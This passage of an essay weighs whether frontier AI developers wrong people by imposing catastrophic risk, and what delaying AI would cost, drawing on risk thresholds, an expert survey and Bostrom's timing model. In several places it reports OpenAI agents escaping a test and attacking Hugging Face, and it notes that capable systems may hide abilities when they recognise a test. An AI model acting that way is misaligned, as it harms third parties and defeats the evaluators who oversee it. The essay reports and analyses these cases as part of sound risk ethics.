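A simpler solution would be to recognise a right only against high risks, but then a company could avoid infringing anyone's right by imposing a small risk on each of many people. In one of McCarthy's examples, a man can dump a noxious chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-100,000 chance of death, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two risks, only dumping in the pond infringes a right. Yet dumping in the river is clearly worse, because the expected number of deaths is one, compared with one hundred-thousandth for the pond.

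Smith objects that McCarthy makes rights too easy to override, since a wish for toast would be enough. He also doubts that McCarthy can distinguish making toast from a game of Russian roulette with one bullet among so many revolvers that playing is no more likely to kill someone than making toast is. McCarthy suggests that the roulette player, unlike the cook, intends to impose a risk. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays only because somebody has promised him a slice of toast. The man doesn't want to endanger anyone, but what he does is still outrageous.

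Smith himself proposes that we have a right against risks whose bad outcome would be normal, meaning that it would need no special explanation. The neighbour's death in Russian roulette would be normal in this sense, because the bullet has to be in some chamber. A fatal toast fire would have to be explained by something like faulty wiring and a cook who had left the house. Smith doesn't discuss AI, but on his test the complaint against a developer depends on how well it understands and controls its systems, as well as on the probability of harm. When OpenAI set agents to work on hacking problems without its usual safeguards, a break-in needed little further explanation. It is far less clear whether human extinction would be a normal outcome of building much more capable systems.

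The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has another answer to the paralysis problem. He thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because most people endangered by cars also travel in them or eat food that came by road, and because drivers need licences and insurance. Frontier AI meets it less easily. A herder who has never used a chatbot has so far gained little from AI and exposes nobody to AI risk in return. Companies could bring the practice closer to fairness without stopping it, by sharing the gains widely and accepting rules that others help to write.

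Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably object to an action, but they disagree about whether to judge this before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a medicine will spare a million people a week's illness but kill one of them, and nobody knows which. Beforehand, each patient has a one-in-a-million chance of death and a near-certain benefit, and most would take it. Afterwards, one patient has died so that the others could avoid a week's illness, and none of them had nearly as much at stake. Judging beforehand lets people ignore a death they know is coming, but judging afterwards could bring back paralysis, since almost any large building project kills somebody.

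This dispute matters for a medical AI tool that is used on millions of patients and rarely makes errors. It matters less for extinction, because everyone would share the same outcome. If the chance of extinction is 1%, each person has a serious complaint before the outcome is known, because she faces a 1% chance of her own death.

### How much risk is tolerable?

Häggström would not object to a new model that had one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of ending civilisation, because crossing the street probably carries a greater risk of starting a global catastrophe. At one chance in a million, the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths, which he considers a great many for one product. He declines to call the risk impermissible on that ground alone, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. The expected toll would rise to 10 billion if he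 included future people, using one estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> may live. He considers this an impractical detour when the people at risk include "you and me and all our loved ones".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept for the sake of advanced AI. His own is 2%, because he hopes AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström says only that his is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%. A Faust parameter is also a personal preference, so Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% risk for himself does not give anyone permission to impose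 it on his neighbours.

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. The expected toll is 0.01 × 8.2 billion, or 82 million deaths, roughly the population of Germany. In this example either everyone dies or no one does, so the expected toll is not a forecast. We can use it to compare this gamble with others, including those that safety regulators allow.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator regards a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A 1% risk spread evenly over ten years would be one in 1,000 per year, ten times the upper limit. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, an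 airliner would have to fly continuously for more than 1,100 years to reach a 1% chance of such a failure, which would endanger only the people on board and beneath it.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that American nuclear regulators also expect reactor designs to keep core damage below one event in 10,000 years, though core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. Purely as an illustration, the paper suggests a limit of one in 100,000 for the risk that AI escapes human control with catastrophic results, and a 1% risk is a thousand times that limit.

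These comparisons show that a 1% chance of extinction would be intolerable by the standards of other dangerous industries, but not that AI carries such a chance. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for decisions about whether a company may release a model to rest on a risk limit alone, and they worry that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk limits to help choose the capabilities at which a company must add safeguards, because capabilities are easier to test, and they say regulators have the best claim to set the limits. When they wrote in 2024, AI companies did not appear to have clear risk limits.

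Wasil and colleagues would make the developer prove that its activities keep risk below a limit set by a regulator, as reactor makers must. Häggström agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that testing can meet it. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users have kept finding new abilities in models for months after release. A capable system might also behave well, or hide what it can do, because it recognises a test. And testers have to run a system before they know whether it is safe to run. The July break-in confirmed this worry about a year after he wrote. Tests can still reveal a danger, but his first two points make a clean result weak evidence of safety, and weakest for the most capable systems.

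### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) tries to put figures on a wide range of these dangers. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks that they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030.

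A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation to something like democracy or privacy. The experts made each estimate twice. One version assumed business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and the other assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are some of the average estimates:

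| Source of risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

With business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five still exceeded 10%, and none fell below 5%.

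Multiplying any of these percentages by 8.2 billion would be a mistake, because a financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe here, and that is very different from extinction. Saeri and colleagues had to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion in a pilot test because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. Adding the percentages together would also be a mistake, because one disaster could fall under several headings. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

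The estimates may also be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join a study of its risks, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe more strictly, as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. These estimates are far lower, though much of the difference comes from the definition. But even the lowest implies an expected toll of 80,000 deaths, which no aviation regulator would accept.

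The experts' ratings of vulnerability and responsibility are more relevant to the complaint about consent. They rated users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but no more than moderately responsible for dealing with it. They gave the greatest responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and judged the developers only moderately to highly vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power have the same imbalance, but compensate for it with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability. They found that such safeguards are only beginning or missing for AI. On Hansson's view, the lack of established safeguards turns an ordinary division of labour into an unfair practice.

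### The sceptics' case

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, object to estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe at all. The probability that a coin lands heads is based on many tosses, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe is based on people's opinions about something that has never happened. They think that calculating with such figures makes ignorance look like rigour. Saeri and colleagues concede part of this, and describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

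*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and raises concerns about their hidden assumptions. The review found that many treated AI as a rival to humans, and that a considerable proportion defined the danger in terms of consciousness or some other inner state. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI development depends. One exception argued that improvement would eventually run into limits of resources and physics. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the scenarios in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should put first.

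Their criticism is a good reason to ask what would have to happen first in any doomsday scenario and who could prevent it, but it is less persuasive as a verdict on the danger. They searched for papers in September 2024 and included only those indexed in two academic databases, although they acknowledge that most of the debate takes place elsewhere. A conclusion can also be true even if the papers defending it are weak. Since then, OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test and attacked another company, which can be explained without assuming that the agents are conscious. The incident was far from extinction, but it means that one step in the doomsday scenarios has now happened.

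The lack of a sound probability is also a problem for the companies. If a developer cannot show that a risk is small, it cannot use McCarthy's test to show that the benefits outweigh the burden. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know whether his brakes work cannot defend himself by pointing out that the pedestrian doesn't know either. How people should act when they disagree about the odds is a separate problem, but disagreement alone does not justify imposing the risk.

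Müller and Spielkamp aim their strongest objection at longtermism, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. They fear that once trillions of future lives enter the calculation, no present injustice will count for much. Their objection doesn't apply to the complaint about consent, which concerns people alive now. That complaint also resembles the approach Müller and Spielkamp prefer, which starts from rights and holds that large benefits elsewhere can't cancel a violation. Someone who rejects every calculation in Häggström's paper could still object to being exposed to AI risk without her consent.

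They are also right that AI's present harms deserve attention, including discrimination by algorithms, poor conditions for workers who train AI, and data centres that spread into communities. These harms are impositions too. An applicant who loses a job because of a biased hiring tool did not consent to that risk. In one respect, her complaint is stronger than that of someone who fears extinction, because she has suffered an actual loss and can name the employer who caused it, without having to estimate probabilities or theorise about future machines.

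Bareis and colleagues worry that warnings about extinction draw politicians' limited attention away from the job applicant. That may well happen, but it would not make the warnings false, and her complaint and the one about extinction often call for the same remedies. A law that lets inspectors into a company and makes the company pay for damage would help both her and people who fear something worse, though a treaty to halt the training of larger models would not help her.

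### Benefits, imagined consent and elected governments

A defender of the companies could reply that the people at risk also stand to benefit. On McCarthy's account, a large enough benefit can justify imposing a risk without consent. But the benefit has to outweigh the burden on each person whose right is at stake, probably by a wide margin, and a patient with an incurable disease may have more to gain from faster progress than a healthy child. Nick Bostrom suggests that developing advanced AI resembles risky surgery for a fatal condition, but surgeons ask for their patients' consent before operating.

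Benefits also cannot justify a risk that a company could have avoided while still providing them. McCarthy's polluter could have disposed of his chemical with complete safety, but it would have been expensive. In the Delphi study, the experts thought that cost-effective measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points. If they are even roughly right, much of the present risk comes from saving money or time, and the cures that AI may bring do not justify that part. Some of those measures are up to governments, so the companies are not solely to blame.

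Another reply is that people would consent if they understood what AI offers. Doctors reason this way when a patient is unconscious and can't be asked, but the public can be asked. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Polls are poor evidence of what people would think after learning more, but these give little support to the claim that people would consent. Using a chatbot isn't consent either, because agreeing to use a company's current product doesn't mean agreeing to its plans for riskier ones.

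The companies have a fair point that nobody can ask 8.2 billion people individually, and McCarthy accepts that someone may skip asking for consent when it would be unduly onerous and the benefits are great enough. Häggström, following Hansson, sees a deeper difficulty. Giving every person a veto would stop all large engineering projects, but it is misleading to speak of informed consent when people have no veto. He therefore calls for democratic rather than individual consent.

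The remaining reply is that elected governments have already consented on their citizens' behalf. Governments often do this legitimately, as when they license a power station that some of its neighbours oppose. But a government has not accepted a risk it has never considered, and failing to forbid something is not the same as approving it. Häggström would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. This is too demanding, since hardly any technology has been a central issue in an election. It would be enough for a legislature to give a regulator the power to refuse permission, and for the regulator to set a limit on the risk after consulting the public, as America's nuclear regulator did in the 1980s.

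Even a government that did all this could consent only for its own people. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and people in Kenya or Brazil have no vote in American elections, although they would die in the same catastrophe. Their consent would require something like an international agreement. Weak democratic consent is a reason to demand better institutions. Whether it could also excuse breaking the law depends on how badly existing institutions have failed.

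### What the complaint supports

A company wrongs people, even if no harm results, when it exposes them to a serious risk that it could reasonably reduce. It also wrongs them when no public body with the power to refuse the risk has accepted it and the company cannot show that the risk is small. Those exposed can demand safeguards that reduce the risk and enough information to check that the safeguards work. They can also demand a say, through a regulator or a treaty, in how much risk remains.

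Compensation is the usual remedy when a risk turns into a loss, and Hugging Face has an obvious claim to it. In a separate article that Rowe cites, McCarthy argues that people can owe compensation even for imposing a risk that never causes harm. But the complaint has to focus more on prevention as the possible outcome gets worse, since after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company could compensate people in advance by giving them a share of its gains, but this would not entitle it to go on imposing a risk that they had good reason to refuse.

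Having these claims does not settle whether people may enforce them themselves. McCarthy allows someone to use force against a person who is impermissibly endangering others if the force is necessary and proportionate. Snatching the roulette player's revolver ends the danger at once and harms only the player. But blocking the entrance to an AI company may not reduce the danger, and may also keep out a cleaner who has endangered nobody.

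## What might be lost if opposition delays AI?

A blockade that fails may do other people little harm beyond making a cleaner miss a shift. One that slows AI down could do far more harm, because any good the technology would do would arrive later, and some of the people it would have saved would die before then. Opponents who count the victims of a future catastrophe also have to count these people, since neither group can be identified in advance.

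In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a detailed case for counting the losses from delay. He is best known for warning that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and he has not withdrawn the warning. In the paper, he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, given that it might kill them and that they will otherwise die of something else.

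### Surgery or roulette?

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view: he counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, which in practice means people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. He thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and restoring old bodies to youthful health.

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. Without an operation, a patient with advanced heart disease might live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill her at once or give her many more years in better health. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy, but a patient who refuses the surgery is still dying of heart disease.

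Bostrom then puts numbers on the choice. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligence held everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, and the only alternative is never to launch it, launching raises life expectancy when

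(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any risk below about 97%.

Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit on *x* would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as present life, the limit would rise to 67%. The result therefore depends on a guess about medicine that nobody can yet check.

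A longer life expectancy also doesn't necessarily make a choice better. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. And the test compares launching now with never launching, whereas many protesters want a pause. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much safer the launch becomes in the meantime.

### How long should the patient wait?

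In Bostrom's timing model, each year of safety research cuts the risk from launching AI by a fixed fraction, but about 2.5% of people die during that year.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. If research cuts that risk by a hundredth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 49.5%. A person with a 97.5% chance of surviving the year would then have a 0.975 × 0.505, or 49.2%, chance of surviving both the year and the launch, slightly below the 50% she would have had without waiting. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, her chance rises to 0.975 × 0.55, or 53.6%, so waiting helps her. If research cuts it by nine-tenths each year, waiting one year raises her chance to about 93% and waiting a second raises it to about 95%, but a third would lower it again because so little risk is left to remove.

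So very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, the first because waiting achieves too little and the second because the work is soon done. The longest waits fall in between. For a starting risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait, counting all years equally | Best wait, with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch |
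| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The last column is for people who care less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life counts for about 3% less with each year of waiting. An expected 1,400 years are then worth about as much as 33 years enjoyed today, and 40 years about as much as 18. With those figures, the limit in the go/no-go test drops from 97% to about 44%, so someone who cares much more about the next decade than about the distant future has far less reason to gamble.

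Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person wants the improvement soon. With the same 3% discount rate and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, doubling the quality of life after launch brings the best wait from 29 years back to zero.

Even in the more cautious versions of the model, the best time to launch can carry a high risk. One version accounts for discounting, better life after launch, and people's reluctance to risk the years they have for a chance at more. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.4 years, when launching still has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. That is about ten times the 2% risk that Scott Aaronson would accept.

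### When a pause helps and when it backfires

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system, because they can then test it and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, developers take five years to build the system, reducing the risk by 5% a year. Once it is built, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and slowly after that. The best pause before deployment lasts about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

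He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build quickly and then hold the finished system back for a while. This counts against opponents who want companies to stop training larger models now, but gives more support to those who want them to delay releasing a system they have already built.

The advice depends on rates of progress that Bostrom assumed for illustration. It also depends on the finished system being safe to keep and study, since in the model, the risk of universal death comes at launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before launch. If a more capable system could break out in the same way, hurrying to build it would bring forward the danger the pause was meant to reduce.

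Bostrom also lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might make matters worse. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and leave people less willing to accept a later one when it would help. Work may move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into military programmes exempt on national-security grounds. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, development could advance suddenly once training resumes. Campaigners may turn violent and make sensible policy harder to pass. A short moratorium may become a permanent ban.

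He does not claim that any of these will happen, and he allows that a failed campaign could still do good, perhaps by winning more funding for safety research. He sees the fewest dangers in a pause by a leading company that uses its lead to take precautions, because this needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a rival catches up. But the leaders are only months apart, so such a pause would be short. An international ban could last longer, but it would need enforcement strong enough to worry anyone who fears an overbearing state.

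An opponent can accept this whole list of possible losses and still press for a pause. But she then has to do more than demand a stop, and say what kind of pause she wants, who would enforce it and what would end it.

### A lottery that kills 97%

Suppose someone offered to let a randomly chosen 3% of humanity live for another 1,400 years if the other 97% died today. The offer would pass the go/no-go test because the average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, but nearly everyone would call it an atrocity. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that his risk figure can stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die, as well as for the chance that everyone does, so the test applies to this case.

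Yet anyone who cares even a little about what happens after their own death should prefer the lottery to a gamble with a 97% risk of extinction. The lottery would leave about 250 million survivors, who could have children and carry on with what people value, while the gamble would probably leave no one. If the lottery is monstrous, it is hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable.

Bostrom replies that the test shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. He adds that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that the lottery would leave people with wildly unequal lives. The first reply is fair, but it means that the test cannot by itself justify a launch. The second does little to defend a developer, because launching a system known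 to be dangerous goes beyond allowing progress to continue. The third is also weak, because few people would think a massacre was better if it killed everyone.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's best-known earlier work supported the opposite view. As he now summarises his paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003), even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction, provided that future generations count. He does not count them in his new paper.

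The omission changes the answer by decades. In the simplest timing model, if each year of waiting cuts the risk by 10%, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because another year of ordinary deaths then outweighs the extra safety. But ordinary deaths do not end the species, so for someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival, the reason not to wait is the chance that something else, such as a war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, an illustrative figure, the same calculation makes waiting worthwhile until the risk of launching is below 1%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes about 38 years instead of nine.

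In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and that humanity might well have died out as a result. Bostrom answered that governments, too, mostly serve the living. They spend much more on present citizens than on preventing climate change, and leave large debts to their successors. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. That seems right, since a parent may spend more on this year's holiday than on her unborn grandchildren and still be appalled to think that nobody will be born after her.

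Bostrom says he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", and treats the interests of existing people as one part of a more complicated view. This approach is reasonable, but it limits what can be concluded from the result, since a view that gives future generations substantial weight may favour a much longer wait.

### Does success bring rejuvenation?

In the model, either everyone dies or everyone's risk of death falls at once to that of a healthy 20-year-old. One participant in the discussion proposed a third outcome, in which the system obeys its owners and they use it to dominate everyone else forever. People who regard that as worse than death would accept less risk than the model suggests, even if extinction were unlikely.

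The medical benefits of AI might also take time to reach patients. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of human-level generality would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach the whole world. A superintelligence could presumably design treatments faster, but somebody would still have to test them in humans and manufacture them. If that took 15 years, a patient with one year to live would gain nothing from a launch today. A one-year delay would make treatment available in 16 years instead, and the people who died because of the delay would be those who died during that extra year, many of whom are healthy now.

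Superintelligence is not the only possible route to longer life, and Bostrom agrees that progress in anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to wait. He calculates that if people were confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with about the same risk of death that they now face in less than ten. Opponents of a rapid launch can therefore respond to the 170,000 deaths a day by supporting medical research that does not need superintelligence, including research that uses narrower AI.

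### Whose preferences?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes the paper for measuring people's well-being without asking what they want. He suspects that the average person would refuse to take seriously an offer of a chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for a risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, even if the risk were 1%. He calls it paternalism to say that such people misunderstand their own interests, and he rejects a version of it that would accept a 95% chance of killing everyone to give people a chance of very long life.

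Bostrom thinks people's concerns for one another roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. He does not extend this reasoning to concern for people not yet born. Critics said that people also want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that most people already find their devices and institutions baffling, and that AI could explain them.

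Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. Bostrom replied in the online discussion that a patient can decide for herself and still want an analysis of the odds. That is true, but the analysis doesn't replace her consent.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that reads as an argument for speed while leaving himself able to say, when challenged, that he was only exploring one perspective. Bostrom does write that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But he opens by stating flatly that developing superintelligence is not like Russian roulette, without mentioning the perspective on which that claim depends. Readers in a hurry will remember the claim without the qualification. Even so, the paper's central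 observation still holds. If AI could save lives, delaying it could mean that people die who would otherwise have been saved, and anyone who gives existing people some weight has to count those deaths.

### Benefits that researchers have measured

Some existing AI tools have been through proper trials, unlike the speculative promises about superintelligence. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software scored each scan, sent most to one radiologist and the most suspicious to two, and marked areas for closer inspection. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women,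 compared with 5.0 without it. It also required 44% fewer readings and produced only slightly more false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Follow-up results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common among women whose scans the software had sorted. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year delayed such a tool by a year, it would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening. Some of the women whose cancers were missed would be worse off, though nobody can say how many would die.

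The evidence on work is more mixed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, comparing those who had it with those who did not yet. Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers gained most. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

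Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised experiment for METR. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed for some tasks but not others. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time. It made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

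That experiment was small, and the tools it tested are now badly out of date. In February 2026, METR said that newer tools had probably made programmers faster, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because many programmers did not want to do tasks without AI. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed has held up better than the finding about speed itself. A company's survey of satisfied users is therefore weak evidence of what would be lost in a delay, because people can be sincerely wrong about the time they save.

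These studies also show how much the harm from delay varies from tool to tool. Anyone who blocks the Swedish screening software has to justify delayed diagnoses. If a programming assistant is held up, its users may lose a good deal of time, though they may save some if they resemble METR's sixteen programmers.

### Who would lose most?

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable should. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are hard have less to lose if it goes wrong. Many ethicists think that benefits to the worst-off deserve extra weight. This view, called prioritarianism, strengthens the case for speed.

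According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average to wait for AI than people in rich countries, a gap that their younger populations narrow but do not close. He also argues that people of 80 still have much to lose by dying, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They valued the time they had, even in poor health, more than outsiders tend to assume.

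His argument is persuasive about who needs help most, but it assumes that help would reach them. He sets aside the question of which countries and companies would profit from superintelligence. Today, new treatments often reach rich patients long before poor ones. If a labourer without a clinic could never have obtained a cure, protesters who delay it do not deprive him of it. A company's prices or his government's neglect may delay his treatment by more years than any blockade. Defenders of rapid development who appeal to the poor should therefore explain how the poor will get the benefits, just as opponents should explain how a pause would end.

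The same question applies to existing tools on a smaller scale. Software that saves radiologists' time could matter most where radiologists are scarce, if clinics there have scanners and can treat the conditions they find. In the customer-support study, beginners gained more than experts, so blocking the assistant would have hurt less skilled staff most. But higher output per hour benefits the employer first. Whether staff share that benefit depends on their pay and on whether the employer decides it needs fewer of them.

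People who would lose from delay have a real complaint against those who cause it, but that complaint does not entitle them to have everyone else put at risk for their benefit.

### What a single product can claim

Bostrom's argument does not justify answering every objection to an AI product by citing the diseases AI will cure, as defenders of AI sometimes do. Delaying superintelligence by a day would cause 170,000 deaths only if the launch were certain to succeed and immediately ended all deaths. Delaying a data centre by a day also does not delay superintelligence by a day, especially if the developer can build the data centre elsewhere.

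There is sometimes a connection. Bostrom points out that chip export controls, taxes on data centres, and laws that make it harder to lay off workers would probably slow AI somewhat, whatever their purpose. Chatbot subscriptions also help pay for research. But anyone who credits a product such as an image generator with future cures on these grounds can't dismiss the future danger as too remote to count against it, because the same money brings both closer.

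Most products have to be judged by what they do. The cancers that the screening software found in Sweden are evidence in its favor. The triage tool in the Californian emergency department likewise needs evidence that it ranks patients with chest pain correctly. Without that evidence, the possibility that some other system will one day cure heart disease is no reason for the hospital to use the tool.

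## How should someone decide when the odds are disputed?

Opponents of frontier AI point to a possible catastrophe and its defenders to possible cures, but nobody has reliable odds for either. Someone deciding whether to join a blockade can't wait for the experts to agree, but she can work out which of the unknown numbers her decision depends on.

### A test for delay

Suppose an act can do good only by delaying advanced AI. It passes a simple expected-value test if

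*q* × (*r* × *H* − *d* × *B*) > *C*.

Here *q* is the chance that the act causes a delay, *r* is how much the delay reduces the probability of catastrophe, and *H* is the number of lives at stake. The length of the delay is *d*, and *B* is the number of lives lost per unit of delay because AI's benefits arrive later. *C* is the act's direct harm, also measured in lives.

Suppose AI deployment is delayed by one year to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people. If AI would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, the delay would lead to 62 million deaths. To save more lives than that in expectation, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 62 million / 8.2 billion, or 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in a hundred, the delay would lead to 620,000 deaths, and a reduction of 0.0076 points would be enough.

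People who disagree about the danger of AI can still agree about a delay. Suppose one person thinks an extra year of safety work would cut the risk by one percentage point, and another thinks it would cut it by 0.01 percentage points. Only the first should favour the delay if AI would prevent every death, but both should if it would prevent one death in a hundred. They therefore most need to know how much AI will improve medicine.

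The chance *q* applies equally to the danger averted and the benefits lost, so an act too weak to delay the benefits is also too weak to avert the danger. A protester who dismisses the lost cures because one blockade will hardly slow anything down can't also claim to have made the world safer. Her critics can't call the blockade futile and also accuse her of killing patients. When *q* is tiny, whether the act is justified depends on its direct harm, and one delayed ambulance can outweigh everything the act might achieve.

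This reasoning doesn't cover acts that reduce the risk without delaying anything. A campaign for an inspection law, for example, might make AI safer without holding up any useful product. In that case *d* is close to zero, and even a very small *r* can be enough to justify acting.

The test counts every death as an equal loss, whatever the person's age. Suppose AI would give the people it saved another ten years each, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead of deaths would then lower the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay from 0.76 percentage points to 0.19. Counting future people would lower it much further. The test also leaves out rights, so an act that passes may still wrong someone. Killing a security guard who has endangered nobody, for example, would pass whenever the sum came out positive.

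### When delay adds to the danger

The test becomes much harder to pass if *r* is negative, meaning that the delay makes a catastrophe more likely. This could happen if careful developers slow down and less careful ones catch up. Anthropic made this argument in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It thought that slowing the technology would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that everyone might be less safe if a slowdown let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

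Suppose a careful developer's system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, a careless rival's would carry 10%, and the careful developer has a 70% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 6.5%. If protests reduce the careful developer's chance of finishing first to 50%, the overall risk rises to 7.5%, so *r* is minus one percentage point and the protesters have added 82 million expected deaths. These figures are invented, but the argument works only if one developer is much more careful than the other and the protests slow the careful one more.

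A commenter in an online discussion of *When AI Builds Itself* asked, "Which less cautious actors, Anthropic?" The question is fair because almost every company can name a rival that it considers worse. The argument about less cautious rivals does not work for the most careless developer, and a company that uses it owes outsiders some evidence that it deserves to lead. Even for a careful company, the danger from a rival is a reason to stay ahead but not to go as fast as possible. For protesters, the argument counts most against singling out the most careful company, which may also be the easiest to embarrass.

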